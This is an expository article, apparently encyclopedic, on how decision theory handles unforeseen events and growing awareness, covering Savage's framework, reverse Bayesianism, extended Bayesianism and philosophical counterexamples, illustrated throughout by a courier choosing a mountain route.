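# Decisions about events that were not anticipated

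## What an unforeseen event does to a decision problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the agent does not know. Its standard form assumes that the agent already has a list of the ways the world might be. The agent gives each of these a probability, gives each possible result a value, and picks the option with the highest average value.

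In practice, people's lists of what could matter to a decision are incomplete. Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, and as Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty*, some people at the time thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Nobody counted the climate among the reasons for or against, since few people knew of the greenhouse effect before the 1970s. An *unforeseen event* is an event that the agent could not describe in its model before the event happened or came to mind. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have produced a fairly small literature on what an agent should do after such an event, and whether it can prepare for one.

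### States, acts and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A *state* is a way the world might be, as the agent's model describes it, and an *event* is a set of states. An *act* is an option open to the agent. It yields one *outcome* in each state, so mathematically it is a function from states to outcomes. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) uses the example of a horse race, in which each state is a different horse winning, an act is a bet, and the outcome is the payoff.

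Suppose a courier is delivering a parcel to a town behind a mountain. She can cross a pass, which may be open or blocked, or take a long road around.

| | Pass open (probability 0.8) | Pass blocked (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the pass | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the long road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the courier. Decision theorists usually obtain them by comparing outcomes with gambles, a method laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. If the quick delivery is set at 10 and the wasted climb at 0, the long road has utility 6 when the courier would be just as content with it as with a gamble that offers a 0.6 chance of the quick delivery and a 0.4 chance of the wasted climb. The end points 0 and 10 are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the courier's preferences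 determine where the long road falls between them.

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the act's outcome in that state:

EU(act) = P(s₁) · u(act in s₁) + P(s₂) · u(act in s₂) + …

Crossing the pass has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the long road scores 6 whatever happens, so the courier heads for the pass.

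Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, using a single set of probabilities and a utility scale. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. The proof requires the agent to rank every possible function from states to outcomes, including ones that nobody could perform, so the states and outcomes must be specified before the axioms can be applied. Steele and Stefánsson see this as a stage in a longer development. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and let only the utilities vary from one agent to another. Savage let the probabilities vary as well, but still took the lists of states and outcomes as given.

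### Small worlds

Savage did not think his theory applied everywhere. He summed up its approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He added that planning a picnic or playing chess by the first principle is "utterly beyond our power", a remark his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Savage meant the theory for *small worlds*, in which looking before leaping is always feasible, according to *Making decisions in large worlds*. In a large world, some problems can be dealt with only when they arise. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage called using his theory outside a small world "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

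*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the problem with an agent who can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti, and who considers only whether it will rain. Buying and saving have a definite value in each kind of weather, but investing is worth 10 if Haiti stays calm and −100 if there is a revolution, whether or not it rains. Investing therefore has no definite value in either of the agent's two states, because each state includes both the case where Haiti stays calm and the case where there is a revolution.

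Coarse states often do no harm. Dekel and colleagues mention the choice of a route to work, where construction sites, ambulances and much else could matter. A driver with a good estimate of the time each route takes can ignore them all. Coarse states do harm when the agent's figure for a cell leaves out something that would change the choice. Savage's ideal excluded this by assuming that the agent's preferences already reflected everything the model left out, so spelling it out could not alter the decision. *Defeasible Decisions*, an older paper put online in 2013, rejects this assumption. It accepts as "a fact of life" that further considerations change the choice, as they do in the courier's case, and its remedy is to enlarge the model over time.

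### The residue on the pass

At the foot of the pass, the courier sees an unfamiliar residue on the rocks and realises that an open pass may be coated with it. Her state "open" now splits into "open and coated" and "open and uncoated". Let *q* be the probability that the pass is coated, given that it is open, and let *v* be the utility of crossing a coated pass.

| | Open and clean | Open and coated | Blocked |
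|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8(1 − q) | 0.8q | 0.2 |
| Cross the pass | 10 | v | 0 |
| Take the long road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Crossing now scores

0.8(1 − q) × 10 + 0.8q × v + 0.2 × 0 = 8(1 − q) + 0.8qv.

The choice depends on both *q* and *v*, and the old model supplies neither. If *q* is 0.1 and *v* is 8, crossing scores 7.84 and remains the better act. If *q* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, crossing scores 4.8 and the long road is better. *v* could also lie outside the old list's range, which ran from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, because a fall from a slippery ledge could be far worse than a wasted climb. If *v* is −20, even a *q* of 0.1 lowers the score for crossing to 5.6.

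The formula also requires the probability of an open pass to still be 0.8 after the discovery, which the courier has not yet justified. If the residue came down with a rockfall, for instance, it may be a sign that the pass is blocked.

### Why conditioning does not help

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, have a standard rule for new information. After learning A, and nothing more, the agent's new probability for any B should be the old probability of B given A:

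P_new(B) = P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

This works well as long as the old model can express A. If a traveller coming down tells the courier that the pass is blocked, and she believes him, the probability of "blocked" becomes 1, crossing scores 0, and she takes the road. The formula cannot be applied when A is "the pass is coated", because her old model contained only four events: open, blocked, open-or-blocked, and the impossible event. The model therefore has no value for P(A) or P(A and B). Steele and Stefánsson distinguish ordinary learning, which constrains the probabilities over a given set of possibilities, from awareness growth, which replaces the set of recognised possibilities with a richer one.

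Seeing the residue brings the possibility of coating to the courier's mind and also gives her evidence that the pass is coated. She can condition on that evidence only after she has added coating to her list and given it a starting probability. She might try to reconstruct the probability she would have given to coating that morning, had she thought of it, and use that as her starting point. This may be sensible, but the number would be a new judgement that her old model did not contain.

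Binmore has a further reason for doubt, which rests on his reading of Savage. He takes Savage to have expected agents to test their snap judgements beforehand, by asking what they would believe if they learned various things and revising until their answers were consistent. On this reading, an agent's conditional probabilities deserve trust because she has done this work. The courier never asked herself what she would think of the pass if she saw a residue. Binmore argues that someone who meets an event whose implications she never explored would be foolish not to think again, and that she may then reverse her view of which of two old events is more likely.

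### Zero probability, ambiguity and ordinary surprise

*Unawareness* means having no place for a possibility in one's model. It differs from giving the possibility probability zero, though the two are easy to confuse. A courier who has considered coatings and ruled them out has a column for them in her table, with outcomes in its cells and a 0 at its head, while an unaware courier has no such column. To distinguish the two cases, Dekel and colleagues propose telling the agent that the event might or might not happen. Because this is a tautology, it should not affect someone who assigned the event probability zero, but it can change the decision of someone who was unaware of it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) makes the same point with the question "Have you considered that…?", which should not move a person who is certain of the answer but may well lead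 an unaware person to reassess everything.

One advantage of a short contract over a long one is that the parties can foresee the near future better than the distant future. Dekel and colleagues argue that if "unforeseen" only meant "probability zero", the parties would see no disadvantage in leaving distant events out of the contract, and so would not see this advantage in keeping it short.

But before the discovery, an observer may be unable to tell the two conditions apart. A courier who has never thought of coatings and a courier who is certain that there are none both score the crossing at 8, and both set off for the pass. Dekel and colleagues report a model by Salvatore Modica, Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon in which the agent tacitly assumes a default, such as "no revolution", about whatever he has not considered. In some settings the model is equivalent to ordinary expected utility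 with zero probability on the unforeseen states, but the equivalence fails when, for example, bankruptcy carries large penalties. Savage called an event *null* if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. Pawitan and Lee observe that this definition also covers events the agent thinks possible but does not care about.

Under *ambiguity*, by contrast, the agent has a complete list of states but does not know their probabilities. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from uncertainty, and to Daniel Ellsberg, who argued in 1961 that many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. A common illustration compares a coin that has been thoroughly tested and found fair with one that has never been examined. A person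 may assign 50–50 to both and still be less willing to bet on the untested coin. Some theorists therefore replace the single probability with a range, such as 45 to 55 per cent for heads. The list of states stays the same, because the coin still lands heads or tails.

Before the courier sees the residue, she is unaware of coatings. Afterwards she is aware of all three states but has no probability for coating. Her situation then looks much like ambiguity, except that one of her outcomes also has no utility. Dekel and colleagues concede that the conceptual distinction between unawareness and ambiguity is hard to make precise in terms of behaviour. In 1998 they knew of no thought experiment that did for unforeseen events what Ellsberg's examples had done for unknown probabilities.

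An ordinary surprise is simpler than an unforeseen event. The courier would be disappointed to find the pass blocked, which she gave a probability of only 0.2, but her table already has a column for it. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish whether the agent planned to learn something from whether the content was familiar. The traveller's news about the pass is unplanned but familiar, so the courier can handle it by conditioning. The harder case is news that is both unplanned and unfamiliar. An agent can also plan to learn something unfamiliar, as when it looks for possibilities that it cannot yet name.

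"Unfamiliar" here is relative to the decision at hand, so the courier may know what ice, oil and algae are. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision without further evidence or reflection. Forgetting a possibility therefore counts as unawareness, as does lacking the concept of it. They treat the two alike because either way the table lacks a column, which affects the decision in the same way. One may find this too generous, since forgetting about ice looks more like a slip than a limit of understanding.

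### Expansion and refinement

A list of states can grow in two ways. *Refinement* splits an old possibility into finer ones, as the residue split "open" into "open and clean" and "open and coated". *Expansion* adds a possibility outside all the old ones. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy has thought only about the level of the rent, and then realises that the owner might sell the flat.

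| | Available at higher rent | Available at same or lower rent | New: sold, no longer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Pays more | Pays the same or less | Loses her home |
| Buy | Owns a flat | Owns a flat | Owns a flat |

The sale is incompatible with both of the old states, so splitting them could not have produced it. If the tenant next hears that interest rates may rise, she can refine the states by dividing each of the three columns according to the interest rate.

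Steele and Stefánsson make the distinction exact by treating each possibility as a conjunction of basic facts. Pure expansions and refinements both increase the number of possibilities, but only a refinement makes any of them longer, as when "open" becomes "open and coated". The courier's refinement is partial because "blocked" is not split. If she cannot cross the pass, it makes no difference to her what covers it.

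Whether a discovery is a refinement or an expansion can depend on what the agent already had in mind. If the courier's "open" meant "passable, whatever the surface", coating refines it, and the 0.8 covers clean and coated crossings together, as the formula above assumes. If she tacitly meant a bare, dry path, "open" never included a coated pass, so the discovery is an expansion. The 0.8 then belonged to the clean pass alone, and the probability of the coated pass has to come from somewhere else.

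### Knowing that something is missing

An agent can be aware that she is unaware of something without knowing what it is. The courier can believe "there is something I have not thought of", say because mountains have surprised her before, but she cannot believe "I have not thought of coatings", because considering that statement means thinking of coatings. The agent in the main model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026) never suspects that her current beliefs are incomplete, however often surprises have overturned her earlier ones. In an extension of the model she does suspect this, but she does not know which models of the world she is neglecting. If she did, she could simply give them a little probability.

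Formal models have trouble even with plain unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the standard state-space model of knowledge leaves no room for it. Their argument is short. They assume that

- an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it;
- an agent who is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it;
- an agent never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.

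In the standard model, an agent also knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose that in some state the courier is unaware of coatings. Then she is also unaware of that unawareness, so she does not know that she does not know of it. But she cannot know of her unawareness in any state. "She does not know of her unawareness" is therefore true in every state, so she must know that it is true, which is a contradiction. The paper attributes this result to the use of states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. A workable model has to keep the analyst's list of states separate from the agent's.

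Steele and Stefánsson use everyday cases to argue against the sceptical view that it makes no sense for an agent to anticipate awareness growth. For example, people go to film festivals partly in the hope of finding genres they have never heard of, and they can easily compare this with an evening at home. A planner who faces such a decision can add a column headed "??" to the table. This column is a version of the *residual state*, or "none of the above".

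The economist David Kreps looked for signs of such awareness in behaviour. Suppose the courier's employer asks her, before she leaves, to sign a rule that fixes what she will do in every case she can describe. If she thought her list of cases was complete, she would lose nothing by signing the best such rule. If she would rather keep some freedom to decide on the spot, and would even pay for it, she evidently suspects the list has gaps. Dekel and colleagues, who survey Kreps's work of 1979 and 1992, add that a taste for flexibility does not reveal which further states the agent has in mind, because the same preferences fit several lists. Later models narrow down the possible lists by letting the agent choose among lotteries as well.

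Economists came to these questions largely through contracts, firms and constitutions. These tend to assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every case, apparently because the people who write them know that they cannot list the cases. Among philosophers of science, Clark Glymour and John Earman discussed in the 1980s and 1990s what should happen to a scientist's probabilities when somebody proposes a theory that nobody had thought of before. The two lines of work have since met. When Richard Bradley took up unawareness as a general problem for rational choice in 2017, he drew on work by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. They proposed that awareness growth should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged, a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*.

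## Carrying old probabilities over to the new states

Before she saw the residue, the courier thought an open pass four times as likely as a blocked one. Under reverse Bayesianism, she keeps that ratio. Let A and B be incompatible possibilities that she already recognised and gave positive probabilities, and let P⁺ stand for her probabilities after the discovery. Then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

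Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from reversing ordinary conditioning. When a Bayesian rules out a possibility, she divides its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to their current probabilities, so their ratios stay the same. When a reverse Bayesian adds a possibility, she takes its probability from the old ones, again in proportion. If she later ruled out the new possibility, conditioning would restore her original probabilities.

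The probabilities of the old possibilities already add up to 1, so an agent can give probability to a new possibility outside them only by lowering theirs. In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) points out that an agent who keeps the old probabilities unchanged must give the new possibility a probability of zero, which conditioning on evidence can never raise.

### States built from acts and consequences

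In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, Karni and Vierø (2010) derived the rule from assumptions about choice. They construct the list of states from the acts an agent can perform and the consequences she thinks acts can have, rather than taking the list as given. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so *m* acts and *n* consequences make nᵐ conceivable states.

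The courier has two acts and three consequences: a quick delivery, a slow delivery and a wasted climb. That makes 3² = 9 conceivable states, of which she takes only two seriously. In both, the road brings a slow delivery. Crossing brings a quick delivery in the state she calls "open" and a wasted climb in the state she calls "blocked". The other seven states, such as those in which the road leads to a wasted climb, are null for her. Karni and Vierø call the non-null states *feasible*.

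Three kinds of discovery can change this picture:

- A new consequence adds states beside the old ones. If the courier comes to recognise "a slippery crossing" as a fourth consequence, she has 4² = 16 conceivable states, seven of them new.
- A new act splits the old states. If she learns that she could send the parcel over the pass by mule, each old state divides into three, according to which of the three consequences the mule would bring.
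- A new link between a known act and a known consequence adds no conceivable states, but it turns null states into feasible ones. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew the bowls and they knew the disease, but they did not think that one could lead to the other.

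### The axioms that connect before and after

Karni and Vierø's agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility at each level of awareness. They use Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's version, which allows an act to yield a lottery in each state. These axioms give the agent one set of probabilities before the discovery and another afterwards, but do not connect the two, so Karni and Vierø add axioms that do.

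*Invariant risk preferences* requires her to rank lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. *Awareness consistency* deals with new consequences. If two acts yield the same consequence as each other in every new state, she must rank them as she did when she considered only the old states. *Projection consistency* deals with new acts. If two acts differ only in two old states, she must rank them the same way as two acts that differ in the same respects on the events those states have split into. The later *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops invariant risk preferences, because Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid had shown in 2018 that it was redundant.

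A pair of bets shows how awareness consistency fixes the ratio. One bet pays the courier 1 unit of utility if the pass is open, and the other pays 4 if it is blocked. At her old probabilities both are worth 0.8, so she is indifferent between them. Now she discovers a third state, in which neither bet pays anything. The bets agree in the new state, so she must remain indifferent, which means that

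P⁺(open) × 1 = P⁺(blocked) × 4.

The ratio is still 4 to 1. The general proof works in the same way. The terms for the new states cancel from both sides of the comparison and leave the old states, weighted by their new probabilities. Since the old ranking fits only one set of probabilities, it follows that for every old feasible state *s*

P⁺(s) / P⁺(all the old feasible states) = P(s).

The converse also holds. An agent who maximises expected utility at both levels, carries her old utilities over and keeps the ratios will satisfy all the axioms. So anyone who accepts expected utility at each level but thinks the courier may change her ratio must reject a linking axiom.

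Karni and Vierø compare awareness consistency with Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts does not depend on the states where they agree. The comparison supports awareness consistency less than it may seem to, because the sure-thing principle constrains a single ranking at a single time, while awareness consistency relates the ranking of someone who has never thought of coatings to that of someone who has. A person can accept Savage's principle and still think that becoming aware of coatings is itself a reason to bet differently on whether the pass is open.

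### The courier's numbers, twice

If "open" meant a bare, dry path, the discovery is an expansion. Suppose the courier gives the coated pass probability *m*. The old states then shrink in proportion, to 0.8(1 − m) and 0.2(1 − m), and crossing scores

8(1 − m) + mv,

where *v* is again the utility of crossing a coated pass.

If "open" meant any passable surface, the discovery is a refinement. The old states still cover every possibility, so keeping the ratio of their probabilities leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the score for crossing is still 8(1 − q) + 0.8qv.

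The two readings can lead to different choices even when the courier thinks a coated pass equally likely on both. Let that probability be 0.4 and let *v* be 4:

| | Open and clean | Open and coated | Blocked | Score for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion (m = 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 6.4 |
| Refinement (q = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5.6 |

The long road scores 6, so she crosses under one reading and takes the road under the other. The choices differ because the expansion drew part of the 0.4 from "blocked", while the refinement left "blocked" unchanged. It seems odd that her route should depend on exactly what she meant by "open" that morning, when she had no reason to decide.

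Karni and Vierø assume that consequences are fully specific from the start, so an old consequence cannot split in two. A slippery crossing is therefore a new consequence, and its discovery is an expansion. Their theorem gives the courier's refinement only if there is a new act whose result depends on the coating, such as sending a mule that walks over clean rock but refuses coated rock. The theorem then preserves the ratio between the total probability of "open" and the total probability of "blocked".

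Other models allow the splitting itself to change the total probability. Karni and Vierø contrast their result with a theory by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin (2010), in which an agent's probabilities depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities to her. In that theory, "open and clean" and "open and coated" could together receive more or less than the 0.8 that "open" had on its own.

### What the rule leaves open

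Reverse Bayesianism does not determine *m* in the expansion or *q* in the refinement, and the courier's choice may depend on them. If *v* is −20, crossing is better under the expansion formula only when *m* is below 1/14 (about 0.07), and reverse Bayesianism gives her no reason to set *m* above or below that value.

Karni and Vierø concede this but do not think the weakness is peculiar to their theory, since standard Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's prior probabilities either. In Savage's theory, the priors come from the agent's preferences among acts, and the probability of a new state can come from her preferences among acts in the enlarged space. The parallel holds for an economist who wants to measure the courier's beliefs by watching her choose, but it is of little use to the courier, who is trying to work out what to prefer.

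Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add the assumption that the outcome of each act is statistically independent of the outcome of any other. Suppose the courier had also given the long road a 0.1 chance of a washed-out bridge, whatever the state of the pass, and now learns that crossing the pass may be slippery, with probability δ. There are two new states, a slippery crossing with the bridge intact and one with the bridge gone. Reverse Bayesianism multiplies the old states' probabilities by 1 − δ but does not determine how δ is divided between the new states. The independence assumption gives them probabilities of 0.9δ and 0.1δ, respectively.

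Whether independence is plausible depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think groundwater contamination from fracking is likely to be independent of a fire from imported liquefied gas. They do not expect independence between catching HIV from shared needles and catching it from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is. Independence is also doubtful for the courier if heavy rain both washes out bridges and coats rocks. Even when independence holds, it does not determine δ. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns δ as part of the discovery, which fits a published finding about a drug better than a smear on a rock. In Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's later version of the model, an agent may hold a set of probabilities after the discovery instead of a single one.

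Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Becker, Melkonyan, Proto, Sofianos and Trautmann, whose experiment on belief revision after unforeseen events produced evidence consistent with reverse Bayesianism. This supports the rule as a description of behaviour. It does not show that people are right to keep their ratios, and the philosophers' objections concern cases in which they would be wrong to do so. Chakravarty and colleagues also mention a criticism by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi (2018), who showed that after the discovery of a new consequence, the model makes no distinctive predictions about choices among the acts that people can actually perform. Its predictions concern bets on states, like the pair above, which an experimenter can offer but which do not arise at a mountain pass.

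### When the discovery is also evidence

The residue may itself be evidence about whether the pass is open. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule for such cases, which he calls *extended Bayesianism*. The agent's new probabilities should be ones she could have reached in two steps:

1. She extends her old probabilities to the richer set of events, leaving the probability of every old event as it was.
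2. She conditions the extended probabilities on what she has learned.

She does not have to go through the steps, as long as some intermediate set of probabilities would lead from her old probabilities to her new ones.

In Piermont's example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has been found to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. Suppose the patient divides C's probability evenly between the two variants.

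| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extending | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After excluding C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

He chose the even division himself. If he had given nearly all of C to C2, A would have ended near 2/3, and if he had given C2 almost nothing, A would have stayed near 1/2. However he divides C, A remains twice as likely as B, because the news excludes no part of either. Piermont proves that the ratio of two old events' probabilities stays fixed whenever the evidence rules out no part of either event. If the evidence rules out part of one but not the other, the ratio can move only in favour of the intact event. Applied to a refinement, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the evidence excludes nothing.

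The courier's evidence behaves differently from the patient's. "There is residue at the foot of the pass" could be true whether the pass is open or blocked, and so could its denial, so the evidence cuts across both of her old states. Extending her probabilities means deciding how likely the residue would be in each state, and conditioning then gives

new odds of open to blocked = 4 × P(residue | open) / P(residue | blocked).

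Suppose that landslides leave this kind of residue and can also block passes. She might put the chance of residue at 0.1 if the pass is open and at 0.6 if it is blocked. Her odds that the pass is open then fall from 4:1 to 2:3, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Crossing can now score no more than 0.4 × 10 = 4, if a slippery crossing is no better than a clean one, so she should take the long road whatever *q* and *v* are. If she had kept the 4:1 ratio, she would have chosen to cross when *q* was small and *v* was high.

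So the ratio should change if she believes what the example supposes about landslides. Extended Bayesianism permits the change but does not require it. When the evidence does not contain the whole of any old event, as here, the rule requires only that old events with probability zero keep that probability. Piermont calls this situation a paradigm shift. He regards the lack of constraint as a merit, since he thinks an agent's old beliefs should limit how she reads new evidence only where the two are related. But this means the rule gives the least guidance when an agent in the middle of a task would most want it. How the ratio changes depends on the two chances of residue, which the courier has to get from whatever she knows about landslides.

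### Discoveries that rule out old states

A discovery can also eliminate a state. Karni and colleagues give the example of an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he won't compete until next year, when he will. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of competing next month instead. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it would mean rehabilitation, which rules out competing next month, and he might never compete again. The discovery adds a state in which the drug ends his career and removes the one in which it lets him compete next month, which was his reason for considering it.

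The 2013 article did not allow for this, because it assumed that every feasible state remains feasible after a discovery. The 2020 version keeps the ratios only among states that are feasible both before and after. Karni and colleagues achieve this by restricting awareness consistency to pairs of acts that agree on the eliminated states as well as on the new ones. Without the restriction, the axiom would require the athlete to keep preferring an act that was better only in a state he has ruled out.

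The weakened rule does not constrain the athlete's probabilities, because only one of his two original states survives and a ratio needs two. It is entirely up to him to judge whether the drug is now more likely to make him lose a year or his career.

Karni and colleagues let evidence eliminate hypotheses but otherwise keep the probability ratios fixed, arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can otherwise only support it. This argument is hard to accept as it stands, because ordinary conditioning changes the ratio between two surviving hypotheses whenever the evidence fits one better than the other. The residue changed the ratio between "open" and "blocked" in this way without refuting either. Piermont's rule allows the ratios of partly excluded events to change, and he shows that a version of it extended to cover new states includes the 2020 rule as a special case.

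It can also matter whether the athlete revises his beliefs in one step or two. He might first realise that the drug could end his career, and only later that it also rules out next month. If he has to decide before the second realisation, he may still take the drug. Karni and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could find out which way people revise their beliefs by asking for betting odds immediately after the discovery and again after a delay.

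### Counterexamples

Karni and Vierø designed reverse Bayesianism for choice problems, but philosophers took it up as a general rule of rational belief. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn applied it to new scientific theories in 2016, and Bradley endorsed it in 2017. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it fails as a general rule. They state the rule only for *basic propositions*, which are simple claims without "not", "and" or "or". They need this restriction because the new state falls under "not open", so adding it has to change the ratio between the probabilities of "open" and "not open".

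Their counterexamples all have the same structure: the new possibility bears on the comparison between two old ones.

Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light would depend on how fast the observer was moving, but none of them had considered special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, they rightly took it to be relevant to that question, and their relative confidence in the two answers changed.

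In the second case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The suggestion lowers the probability you give to an affair relative to the probability that they are just good friends.

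The third counterexample is a refinement. You are going to the cinema and know that the film will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose, for illustration, that you began with a probability of 0.5 for each genre. You now give easy language a probability of 0.9, and you think a thriller has a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the ratio of its probability to that of a comedy rises from 1 to 1 to nearly 2 to 1.

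Steele and Stefánsson consider several defences of the rule. One is that the old propositions do not survive the discovery, so that "they are having an affair" means something different once you consider the party. The rule then holds, but only because it no longer applies to the beliefs in question. They find this ad hoc and think it more natural to let the agent's propositions stay the same. Another defence is that the cinema case only corrects careless thinking, since you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but not the idea that language could make a film difficult.

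The most promising defence of fixed ratios is to separate two steps, much as extended Bayesianism does. The agent's awareness first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be odd, because nothing would prompt the learning. This is a fair objection in the cinema example, where you only thought and received no news, but not in the courier example, where the courier has the residue in front of her. In other cases, the existence of the new possibility can itself be the news. Piermont describes a card player who thinks his opponent is irrational because her moves make no sense under the rules. He then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing definite about the rules of either, but it now seems much more likely that she is playing sensibly by different rules.

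Romanovskiy similarly accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions, and offers counterexamples of his own, but he thinks it can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. Under such a procedure, the courier might first add coatings to the table with the 4 to 1 ratio unchanged. She would then adjust the ratio if anything she believes about coatings favours "open" or "blocked".

### Awareness Rigidity

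One might hope that a more basic principle survives the counterexamples. Even if the thought of a surprise party changes your view of the affair, your view *on the assumption that there is no party* could stay where it was. Steele and Stefánsson call the principle *Awareness Rigidity*. Let T\* be the proposition that covers just those new possibilities that correspond to the whole of the old space. Then for every old proposition A,

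P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A).

Suppose you saw your partner at the door and gave an affair a probability of 0.9 and warm friendship 0.1. You now give the party a probability of 0.5, and you assume that only warm friends would plan one. The probability of an affair falls to 0.45, and that of warm friendship rises to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The odds of an affair against warm friendship have changed from 9:1 to 9:11, which violates Reverse Bayesianism. If there is no party, the odds are still 9:1, so Awareness Rigidity holds.

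The example also shows why the problem never arises in Karni and Vierø's framework. Their proof yields the same equation, with the old feasible states in place of T\*. But in their framework every new state is incompatible with every old one, so a new state cannot add to the probability of an old state as the party added to the probability of warm friendship. The two principles therefore coincide for expansions.

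In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so T\* is certain and the condition reduces to P⁺(A) = P(A). The cinema case violates this condition because the probability of a thriller rose from 0.5 to 0.66. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general requirement, but they leave open whether a rational agent could ever violate it in a pure expansion.

In Steele and Stefánsson's model, a possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the agent recognises. When she adds a proposition, every possibility must also assign a truth value to it, so strictly speaking the new space has no members in common with the old one. Conditioning is conservative because one can separate the beliefs that the evidence affects directly from those it leaves unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this separation is impossible once the space has changed,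 and hence that there is no general notion of conservative change for growing awareness.

The diagnosis explains why the ratios are not guaranteed to hold, but not when they fail. The space is replaced just as thoroughly in the harmless cases, where Steele and Stefánsson agree that keeping the ratio is intuitively right. For example, realising that films vary in difficulty need not change your view of whether tonight's is French or German. The harmful cases are those in which the discovery is evidence for one old possibility over another, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest that reverse Bayesianism holds when it is not. Under this much more modest rule, the courier may keep her 4 to 1 ratio if coatings are irrelevant to whether the pass is open, but she has to judge the relevance herself.

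### Mahtani's objection and three replies

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general version of the rule, which Bradley endorses, and argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results. She holds that one has to consider the attitudes agents are disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of to get those results.

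Two couriers both assign a probability of 0.8 to the pass being open and 0.2 to its being blocked, and neither has thought of coatings. The first grew up among landslides and, if asked, would have said that a coated rock face means a blocked pass. The second would have had no opinion. When they see the residue, it seems right for the first to lower her probability that the pass is open and for the second to keep hers the same, at least for the moment. A rule that takes only the old probabilities as its input has to treat the two couriers alike, because their old probabilities are the same.

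Bradley, Roussos and de Canson each dispute a different premise of the critics' argument. Bradley disputes the claim that there is nothing general to conserve. In a passage from his 2017 book that Steele and Stefánsson quote, he says conservative change preserves an agent's relational beliefs, meaning her conditional probabilities. Her new probabilities for the old propositions, given the old domain, should equal her old unconditional ones. He returned to belief change under growing awareness in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley, 2022), a reply to several critics. Steele and Stefánsson also credit him with suggesting that a modeller could place the agent's limited view inside a larger, fixed space, where she implicitly gives zero probability to whatever she has not thought of. They reply that this describes the agent from a wiser point of view than her own, which they see no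 need to include in a model of how her own concerns change. Bradley's principle also gives the wrong answer for the courier with landslide experience unless he treats the sight of the residue as separate evidence. In a refinement, the old domain covers every possibility, so she would otherwise have to keep her probability of 0.8.

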